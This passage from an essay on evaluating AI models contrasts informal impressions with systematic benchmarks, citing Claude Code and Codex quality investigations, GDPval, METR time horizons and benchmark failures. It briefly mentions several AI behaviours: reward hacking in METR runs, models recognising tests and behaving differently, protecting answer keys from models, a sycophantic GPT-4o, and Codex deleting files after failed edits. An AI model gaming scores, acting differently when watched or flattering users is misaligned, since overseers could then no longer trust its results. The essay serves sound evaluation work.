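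Even so, the complaints were slow to reveal the problem. The first fault began on 5 August, but Anthropic initially could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and corrected the routing on 4 September. Users' reports also didn't point to a single cause, because each fault produced different symptoms on different systems.

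Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a new round of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Dates | Effect | What formal checks showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Users said Claude Code felt less intelligent | Slightly lower intelligence, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
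| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Claude forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools | The change passed code reviews and automated tests |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Claude's programming got worse | No decline at first, then a 3% drop in a broader set of tests |

Willison (2026) writes that the many complaints were grounded in real problems, but that the models themselves did not cause those problems. Users who concluded that Anthropic had made Claude itself less capable had therefore noticed a real change but misidentified it.

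Some of the three changes support the defense of vibe checks more than others. Anthropic had already found in testing that less reasoning slightly lowered the model's intelligence, but it misjudged how much customers would mind, and their complaints corrected this.

The deleted reasoning is a better example of a bug that formal tests missed. It began only after a user had left a session idle for more than an hour, which the tests didn't cover. Anthropic's staff also missed it, even though they were using Claude Code themselves. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and many staff weren't using the exact public version. Informal use finds unexpected problems only if people use the same product as the public, in enough different ways.

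Anthropic used a formal test to measure the effect of the writing instruction. It removed lines from the model's instructions to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed the 3% drop. A single user could hardly have measured this. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks completed, with the usual error rates, would take about 2,900 tasks on each version, and the instruction was in place for only four days.

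Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the faults because people sent in their problems or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. An engineer can rerun an example like that, which makes it much more useful than a general feeling that the model has become worse.

### A wave of complaints about Codex

The successes would be less impressive if users complained just as loudly when nothing had changed. In autumn 2025, more and more people said that OpenAI's Codex had gotten worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the rest of the Codex team, 2025) describes an investigation that found no single large fault to explain a steady decline.

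The team moved all of OpenAI's staff onto the version that customers used, examined more than 100 reports a day and assigned a group of engineers to test one possible explanation after another for a week. It ran evaluations on each type of hardware and on every version of the Codex command-line program from 0.40 onwards. It also examined two months of changes to the model's instructions and concluded that they hadn't made Codex worse.

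The engineers did find smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. A bug that could make the model change language mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. In rare cases, after failing to edit a file, Codex deleted it and tried to create it again, which could cause trouble if it was interrupted partway.

Some of the decline may have come from changes in how people used Codex. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to take in, Codex replaces it with a summary and continues. A growing share of sessions relied on these summaries, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose. Users had also connected more outside tools to Codex over time, and in the team's evaluations Codex did better with simpler setups. Someone who gave Codex longer and more complicated work could therefore get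 worse results from an unchanged model.

Users also complained that tasks took much longer than they expected, but the team's measurements showed that response times had improved overall. In a few of the reported sessions, Codex had kept retrying a task and waiting longer each time. Those users had a real problem, but it wasn't evidence that Codex had become slower in general.

OpenAI found little support for the broad claim that Codex had been getting steadily worse. But it was investigating its own product and could have missed problems in a week's search, so the complaints can't be called unfounded. To a user reading complaints online, the claim about Codex would have looked much like the claim about Claude Code the following spring, which was largely correct.

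We can't work out from these cases how often users' complaints are right. A company has much more reason to publish a detailed account when it finds a serious fault than when complaints lead nowhere. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* is unusual in describing a search that found little, so the published record probably makes users' complaints look more reliable than they are.

### From an oddity to a measurement

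Noticing a problem informally can be the first step to measuring it. OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which no ordinary benchmark would count. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company and some users noticed a bigger increase after GPT-5.4.

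OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the company retired a personality setting called "Nerdy", after which mentions of goblins and similar creatures became less common in GPT-5.4. The company also removed a training reward that had favored these mentions and filtered words for such creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. When staff began testing that model in Codex, they immediately noticed how often it mentioned goblins, and counts from real use confirmed that the mentions had become more common again.

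Once someone has noticed the goblins, a computer can count them across millions of answers. Nobody would have thought to count them without that first impression, but only the count could show how fast the habit was growing and whether a change in training had reduced it.

Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, tried to automate the noticing as well. They define a vibe as a scale on which people can perceive two texts to differ, such as from formal to friendly. To be useful, it has to meet three conditions:

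1. Different judges mostly agree on which of two answers is higher on the scale.
2. One model's answers are consistently higher than the other's.
3. The difference helps to predict which answer people prefer.

The system begins by showing GPT-4o small batches of paired answers from two models and asking how they differ. Two other language models then judge which answer in each pair is, for example, friendlier. They see each pair twice, in both orders, and a judge whose verdict depends on the order counts as seeing no difference. The second condition has a simple score:

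Separation = (pairs where model A is higher − pairs where model B is higher) / all pairs

If A is friendlier in 50 of 100 pairs, B in 20, and the other 30 are tied, the score is 0.3. The system discards a scale if it scores below 0.05 or if the judges agree too little on it. It then goes back to the pairs where it couldn't tell the models apart and looks for differences it missed.

Dunlap and colleagues ran the system on Arena conversations with Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 and found that Llama was friendlier, funnier and more willing to say controversial things. A statistical model using the ten most useful scales was right 80% of the time about which model had written an answer, but only 61% of the time about which answer the user preferred. Guessing would be right half the time in both cases. Two models can therefore have very recognizable styles without users strongly preferring either, and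 neither figure measures which model is more capable.

Informal judgement does better in the comparison with people. An earlier team asked 200 people to describe how ChatGPT's answers to questions differed from human ones, and drew ten observations from their descriptions. VibeCheck found eight of these on its own, but missed that ChatGPT focuses strictly on the question while people wander from it, and that ChatGPT may make up facts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o failed to propose these two differences because they reflect its own weaknesses.

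Made-up facts are also the difference that matters most for capability, so noticing them is a real success for human observers. But each observer had read 100 to 200 sets of answers alongside human answers to the same questions, while a user who tries five prompts has neither that much practice nor human answers to compare against.

### Different winners for different users

A vibe check can also reveal that a model suits a particular person better than a standard test would suggest. Itzhak and colleagues built an automated version of the practice that shows how this could happen. It starts with a short description of a user, such as a beginner learning Python. A language model expands this into a profile of what the user asks for and values in an answer, then rewrites programming problems from a benchmark as that user might phrase them. Language models then act as judges, comparing two models'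 solutions from that user's point of view. If only one solution passes the benchmark's tests, it wins. Otherwise, the judges weigh qualities such as clarity, tone and how tiring the answer is to read.

The team wrote four imaginary users and sampled 100 problems from each of two benchmarks. As a control, it also reworded the problems without adding anything about the user. These are GPT-5.1's win rates on one of the benchmarks against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model:

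| User | Original problems | Neutral rewording | Rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The judges knew they were choosing for a beginner, but the original problems didn't tell the models this. GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while the smaller model explained everything like a tutor, which suited beginners and annoyed experts. When the prompt made clear who was asking, GPT-5.1 won most of the comparisons for the beginner. Neutral rewording hardly changed the results, so the reversal came from the information about the user or from other changes in the personalized prompts, such as extra length and constraints.

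The results show differences in fit and almost nothing about capability. A model won automatically whenever it alone passed the tests. On the original problems, GPT-5.1 won only 1% of comparisons for the intermediate learner, so it can have been the only model to pass on at most about 1% of problems. It won 91% for the advanced developer, so the smaller model can have been the only one to pass on at most about 9%. The models were nearly equal on correctness, and the 90-point gap between the two users came almost entirely from what the judges thought each user would value.

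The size of the effect varied between pairs of models. For the beginner, GPT-5.1's win rate against the older GPT-4o rose from 9% to 94% with personal prompts, but Qwen3-32B's win rate against the smaller Qwen3-14B stayed at 54%.

These judgments come from language models and concern four invented people. Six graduate students checked a small sample and agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time on the original problems. On the rewritten problems, where the answers were longer and harder to compare, agreement was lower and the results were inconclusive. The experiment therefore shows that changing the prompt and criteria can reverse an LLM judge's choice, but it doesn't show that real beginners would change their minds in the same way.

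If real users do behave like this, someone choosing a programming assistant should try the options on their own work, in their own words. For the same reason, they should be wary of recommending their choice to a colleague with different habits.

### Finding a problem and ranking models

In these cases, impressions worked best for finding problems, because one good example can be enough. A user who sees one Thai greeting in an English answer can tell that something is wrong without any expertise. Ranking two models requires a fair sample of what each does, which the problems people happen to notice don't provide.

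A large group of users is also much more likely than a benchmark to encounter a rare fault. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, a benchmark of 500 questions has about a 5% chance of triggering it. In a million ordinary requests, it will appear about 100 times. If one in 20 of the people who encounter it reports it, the company will receive about five reports, which could be enough to start an investigation.

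Those five reports are weak evidence of how common the fault is, because nobody knows what share of the people affected wrote in. They are equally weak evidence for comparing models, since a model with ten times as many users as another will get about ten times as many complaints about the same fault. People also read each other's complaints, so a popular post can make thousands of users notice a weakness that was always there.

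The cases also suggest that impressions are a poor guide to the size of a problem and can understate or overstate it. OpenAI's designers thought the sycophantic GPT-4o was *slightly* off, but the company withdrew it within days. Many Codex users believed they were seeing a general decline, but the engineers found a collection of small faults and changing habits.

Companies can sometimes act on impressions without measuring anything. Anthropic restored the higher reasoning setting simply because customers said they wanted it. But to fix the other two faults in Claude Code, it had to find out which change had caused which symptom, and that took reproducible examples and controlled tests. The failures of benchmarks are a good reason to listen to users' suspicions, but those suspicions are still not enough to rank models.

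### Can experienced users sense a larger model?

Some people claim that experienced users can recognize "big model smell", meaning that they can sense a model's general ability without finding a particular error. This claim goes further than anything in these cases. The best evidence for it here is that users complained Claude Code felt less intelligent soon after Anthropic reduced its reasoning. The model was the same, so a new personality is unlikely to explain the complaints, and the difference in Anthropic's own tests was slight.

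But this was not a blind test. Anthropic had explained the change in a message inside the program, and people who have just read that a model will reason less may start to notice its mistakes. Users were also comparing Claude Code with their memory of it from the previous week, and someone trying an unfamiliar model has no such memory.

VibeCheck suggests another explanation for apparent successes. If a few scales of style are enough to identify a model 80% of the time, an experienced user may recognize the style of a model they already know is large and mistake this for sensing its size. Prior knowledge could also explain Karpathy's confidence in GPT-4.5's writing, since he knew which answers it had written.

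A blind experiment could settle the question. Researchers would take pairs of models that a company had trained on the same data and by the same method, differing only in size, and confirm on hard tasks that the larger one was more capable. They would then remove the obvious clues by making both models answer at the same speed and at similar length and blocking questions about their identity. If a system like VibeCheck could still identify the larger model by its style, the researchers would need to choose a different pair.

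The participants should be people who say they have this ability. Each would spend an hour on their own work with each model in a pair, without knowing which was which, and then say which was larger. Twenty pairs would take a 40-hour week. Someone who is right 80% of the time would have about an 80% chance of getting at least 15 right, while someone who is guessing would have a 2% chance. If 50 people took part and all were guessing, about one would still reach 15, so the researchers should use new pairs to retest everyone who does.

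Some pairs should match a large old model against a small new one that does better on the tasks, to separate size from capability. A participant who keeps choosing the old model can sense size, or something that goes with it, but would be a poor guide to which model to use. Other pairs should contain the same model twice, with different instructions about style, to catch participants who respond only to the writing.

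## What a systematic comparison has to do

Each fault of a vibe check points to something that a better comparison must do:

| What goes wrong | What to do instead |
|---|---|
| People mean different things by "better" | State the decision first |
| Strong models all do well on easy prompts | Draw tasks from the intended use, at a difficulty where models sometimes fail |
| Names and the order of the answers sway judges | Hide the names and randomize the order |
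| Judges miss errors and reward style | Score against ground truth where it exists, and otherwise use qualified graders with a written rubric |
| A model's answers vary from run to run | Run each task more than once |
| People stop testing once they see a winner | Fix the number of tasks beforehand |
| A lucky lead looks like a real one | Report the margin of error |
| Models may have seen famous tests in training | Keep the tasks private |

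A comparison has to start with the decision it will inform, because that decision can change which model comes out ahead. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch AI's overall index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on 164. Jaeho Lee breaks the index down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167, so a mathematician and a programmer asking which model was best should have received different answers.

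A systematic comparison has to fix the number of tasks in advance. Someone who checks the score after every 20 tasks in a 200-task test, and stops at the first statistically significant result, has ten chances to mistake noise for a real difference. This raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to nearly 20%.

### Two models on the same tasks

Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 200 tasks. A solves 150 and B solves 140:

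| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 120 | 30 |
| A fails | 20 | 30 |

On 150 of the tasks, the models got the same result, so those tasks don't help to rank them. If the models are equally good, each of the other 50 is like a coin toss. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only these:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of tasks that only A solved and c is the number that only B solved. The result is (30 − 20) / √50 = 1.41, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. A's lead is five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +12.

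With the same proportions on 1,000 tasks, A alone solves 150 and B alone solves 100. Then z = 50 / √250 = 3.16, and equal models would produce a gap at least this large only about once in 500 tries. The lead is still five points, but the interval now runs from about 2 to 8.

A comparison needs fewer tasks if both models attempt the same ones. Detecting this lead with 80% power takes about 780 shared tasks, but it would take about 1,250 tasks per model if A and B attempted different sets.

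The example also shows that choosing hard tasks by collecting one model's failures can mislead. A user of model B might save the tasks it gets wrong and try them on A. In the table, B failed 60 tasks and A solved half of them, so A would look far superior. But a user of A who did the same would find that B solved 20 of A's 50 failures, and might switch to B. It is safer to choose tasks by type, or to use a third model to identify the hard ones.

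### How OpenAI built GDPval

Most kinds of professional work have no answer key. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to measure such work. The team took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked the occupations with the highest total wages, counting only those done mostly on a computer. This gave 44 occupations, including pharmacists, financial advisors and software developers.

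Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document or other product the professional delivered. Completing a task takes an expert about seven hours on average. At least three people reviewed each task.

For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and a professional. Each model did every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The margin of error for a win rate would be about ±2 points if all these comparisons were independent, and almost ±7 if the nine comparisons for each task always came out the same way. The true margin is somewhere in between.

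Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional 47.6% of the time. It excelled at layout, while GPT-5 excelled at following instructions and calculating correctly. The expert graders' judgments therefore also combined presentation with accuracy, and someone who mainly needs correct calculations might reasonably prefer GPT-5.

The blinding was also imperfect. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. The team left these clues in because removing them would have changed the work.

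A win rate also doesn't show how serious each loss was, since a dull report and a dangerous mistake count equally. The team had other experts review a sample of GPT-5's losses, and these experts rated about 29% of them bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use. In 23% of cases, they preferred GPT-5's work, disagreeing with the first grader. In most of the remaining cases, GPT-5's work was usable but weaker than the professional's.

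Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out what the win rates mean for someone who tries a model once, checks its work and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

Expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

For deciding whether to adopt a model, the expected time to complete a task with it is more useful than a ranking. This is the time the model takes plus the time spent checking its work, plus the time an expert would need alone multiplied by the share of tasks the model doesn't win. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as an expert, but checking took 109 minutes and it won only 39% of the time, so the expected time is about 360 minutes, compared with 404 without AI. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, and its expected time is about 464 minutes, an hour longer than without AI.

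The tasks are more fully specified than most work, because each request contains everything the model needs. When the team cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

### When a language model can replace a human grader

Grading is GDPval's biggest cost. At 109 minutes and $86 per comparison, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000. The real figures are probably lower, because 109 minutes is the average for an expert's first grading of a task, and later gradings should go faster. Even so, few organizations could afford to grade every new release this way, so OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5.

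The automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If the grader and the experts all make mistakes independently, this five-point gap means that the grader would make over 40% more errors than an expert, because an expert would be right about 82% of the time and the grader about 74%.

The automated grader also agreed less with experts about work from OpenAI's own strong models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favor their own answers. Such a grader could rank OpenAI's models too high even if it graded many more tasks. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, so a grader that agrees with experts on weak models may still fail on strong ones.

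An LLM judge can replace a human fairly safely when it only has to match an answer to a key, for example by deciding whether "three quarters" and "0.75" are the same. If it has to decide which of two reports is better, someone should validate it first on the kind of answers it will grade:

1. At least two qualified people grade a random sample of the answers blind, and the judge grades the same sample.
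2. The judge sees every pair in both orders. If its verdict changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.
3. The team compares the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, separately for each model.

Raw agreement can mislead here, as it did with the Persian idioms. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends a measure that corrects for chance agreement and fits the task. Krippendorff's alpha can handle several graders who each skip some answers, and Gwet's AC1 is more stable when nearly all answers get the same label. James also advises reporting confidence intervals, because a small sample can make a poor judge look good.

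A team can also use the human grades to correct the judge's result:

Corrected win rate = judge's win rate on all pairs + (people's win rate − judge's win rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge gives model A a win rate of 58% on 2,000 pairs. On a sample of 200 other pairs, the judge also gives A 58%, but people give it 52%, so the corrected win rate is 52%.

This correction helps only if the judge agrees with the human graders often enough, which in a close contest means more than 75% of the time. At 66% agreement, the corrected figure has a margin of error of about ±8 points, which is worse than the ±7 from the 200 human grades alone. At 90%, the margin falls to about ±5, which would otherwise take 400 human grades.

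### METR's time horizons

METR avoids most of these grading problems by using tasks that a computer can score. Its *time horizon* expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

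P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

This is the curve from item response theory, with the human time, t, in place of difficulty. The number β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. If β is 0.7, a model with a horizon of four hours has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task.

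The horizon measures how long tasks take human professionals, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The professionals were new to each task, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to two hours' work by a new hire. Someone who knows the project might do the same work much faster.

Attempting each task six times adds less information than it might seem. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success was 50% on each mixed task, making six attempts per task instead of one would improve the precision of its score in this range only as much as adding about 38% more tasks. Repeated attempts are more useful for comparing two models on the same tasks, because tasks that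 both models always pass or both always fail add nothing to the difference between their scores.

People at METR also review suspicious runs for *reward hacks*, in which a model gets the points without doing the task. A full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

In 2026, METR began to run short of tasks hard enough to test the newest models. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, but even that set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called the new set "now nearly saturated".

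When a model fails too few tasks, the data hardly determine where its success curve crosses 50%. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in the statistical model had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

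METR responded with longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

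Comparing models is difficult partly because important work often has no automatic score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The best recent models, such as Opus 5.5, rate "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

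The November figures are more reliable as a trend than as exact lengths. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be 12 or 62 hours. Such an error would shift all the models in the same direction, so it would have little effect on their ranking.

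A gap between test tasks and real work would matter to anyone who takes a time horizon of "27 hours" literally. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from Epoch's index are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. The estimates from Epoch's index are extrapolations, not METR's own measurements, so the ratios don't show that METR measured incorrectly. But METR agrees that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

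### How benchmarks fail

Systematic comparisons can fail in as many ways as vibe checks. The simplest failure is saturation, as happened with FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

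OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test. The published percentages fit a set of 41 problems, so Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is four problems. Even if Astra solved every problem Fable solved and four more, two equally good models that differed on four problems would split them 4–0, in one direction or the other, one time in eight. The test could clearly show how far models had come since 2025, but it was too small to rank the top two. Even a much better model than Astra could solve only one more problem.

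Tests can also leak. Many benchmarks are public, along with their answers, so models may learn them in training. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It therefore built a second version from flaws of the previous three months:

| Model | Original ExploitBench | New version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
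| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

The drop doesn't show how much the leak raised the score, because the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. But anyone relying on the perfect score would have greatly overestimated Astra's ability to exploit new flaws, even though the ranking of the two models did not change.

Keeping tasks secret prevents some leaks but makes a test harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI published the 220 GDPval tasks so others could use them, but future models may train on them. METR keeps tasks private and will test an open model only through a provider that doesn't retain the data. Testers also have to protect a secret answer key from the model itself, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

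Companies can tune the test conditions as well as the model. One of those conditions is the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model solves unfamiliar environments. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which treats all providers alike, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. OpenAI says its harness changes two settings to match real use better and doesn't specifically target the test.

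Either number may be right, depending on the decision. Someone who will use Astra with OpenAI's harness should look at its score there. But comparing that 99.9% with another model's score on the standard harness would mix differences between the models with differences between the harnesses. Even instructions can make a large difference. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate on GDPval by five points, as much as A's whole lead in the paired example, mostly by telling it to check its work and layout.

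OpenAI's published scores are also the highest that each model achieved at any effort setting. As with the private variants on Arena, picking the best of several scores rewards luck, and a customer who uses a cheaper setting won't get the same results.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did with the pelican. This is a bigger problem for tests of behavior than for tests of ability. A model can't prove a theorem just by recognizing that the theorem comes from a benchmark, but recognizing a test could make it more careful or honest than usual. Real requests from past work are less recognizable than polished exam questions, which is another reason to use them.

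Finally, good tests become more expensive as models improve. To time two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours each, a team would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work before testing any model. By the time the team finished, those tasks might also be too easy to distinguish the best models.

### Interviewing a model for a job

In One Useful Thing, Mollick argues that informal impressions can be enough for individuals choosing a model, but that a company that will use one to advise on thousands of decisions should treat the choice like hiring. He says the company should give the models realistic work, repeat the test and have experts grade the answers, because public benchmark scores are too limited a basis for the choice.

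Mollick tried this with an idea for a company called GuacaDrone, which would deliver guacamole by drone. He asked several models to rate its viability from 1 to 10, ten times each. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they differed widely between models. Grok rated it as a great idea, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave it lower scores. Mollick would have given it a 2 or less. A company could not have learned from benchmark scores that one model would consistently rate its ideas three or four points higher than another.

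Ten answers from each model can show that the models differ on GuacaDrone, but not that Grok is too optimistic about businesses in general. To show that, a company would need to ask about many business ideas, preferably old ones whose outcomes it already knows.

The comparison with hiring counts against vibe checks, which resemble unstructured interviews. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind and forms an overall impression. In a structured one, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers by a fixed standard. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) puts the correlation with later job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. If scores and performance follow bell curves, the candidate who interviews better out of a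 random pair will be the better worker about 64% of the time with a structured interview and 56% with an unstructured one.

Interviewers don't seem to notice how little they learn. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), Dana, Dawes and Peterson had students predict other students' grades from past grades and, in some cases, an interview. The interviews made the predictions worse. Some interviewees secretly answered at random, yet interviewers were just as confident in their impressions of these students.

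These numbers describe people, so they don't carry over to language models. A company can have an AI model do the actual job a hundred times before choosing it, which no human candidate would agree to. If the company only chats with the model, it gives up its main advantage over an ordinary employer.

### A comparison that fits into one day

One person can follow most of these rules in a working day, provided that the tasks have answers they can check quickly:

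1. Write down the decision, such as "switch our invoice questions to model A if it is more accurate, and otherwise keep model B, which is cheaper".
2. Take 100 tasks from recent work, by date rather than from memory. Leave out types of task that any strong model would get right. For each task, write down what a correct answer must contain before seeing what the models produce. This takes about two and a half hours if the work is already finished and the answers are known.
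3. Give every task to both models in new conversations, with the settings and tools that you would really use. Choose settings that stop the companies from training on your tasks. A short script can do this in half an hour.
4. Have the script remove the models' names and shuffle the answers. Mark each answer right or wrong using only the written criteria. At a little over a minute each, 200 answers take about four hours.
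5. Count the tasks that only A got right and those that only B got right, then calculate z and the margin of error.

If a program can mark the answers, it is worth running every task three times and comparing the averages. This includes tasks on which the models got the same result, because luck affects those results too. If the tasks have no right answers, the same procedure works with blind preferences, but it measures preference or fit. With 100 pairs of answers, it can reliably detect a difference only if one model's win rate is about 64% or higher.

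The criteria should be facts that someone can check, such as whether the total matches the ledger. A criterion like "depth" can lead markers to score by overall impression, as Oliveira and colleagues found even among academics with a detailed scoring form. In a team of three, each person can prepare and mark 100 tasks, and all three should mark the same 20 answers to see whether they apply the criteria the same way.

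The smallest difference that such a test can detect depends on how often the models get different results. If they differ on a quarter of the tasks, as in the paired example, these are the leads that a test would detect 80% of the time:

| Number of tasks | Smallest detectable lead |
|---|---|
| 50 | 19 points |
| 100 | 14 points |
| 200 | 10 points |
| 300 (a team of three) | 8 points |
| 800 | 5 points |

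In a day, one person can therefore find out that one model solves 80% of their tasks and another 66%, but can't distinguish 75% from 70%. If there are 25 tasks that only one of the two models solves, the better model has to solve at least 18 of them to show a difference. If the same person kept the tasks private and added 50 every three months, they would have 300 after a year and could use them all to compare the next pair of models.

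A user can sometimes choose between two models even when a comparison doesn't show which is better. If A alone solves 15 of the 100 tasks and B alone solves 10, A could be anywhere from 5 points worse to 15 points better. A user who would pay for A only if it were 20 points better can keep the cheaper model.
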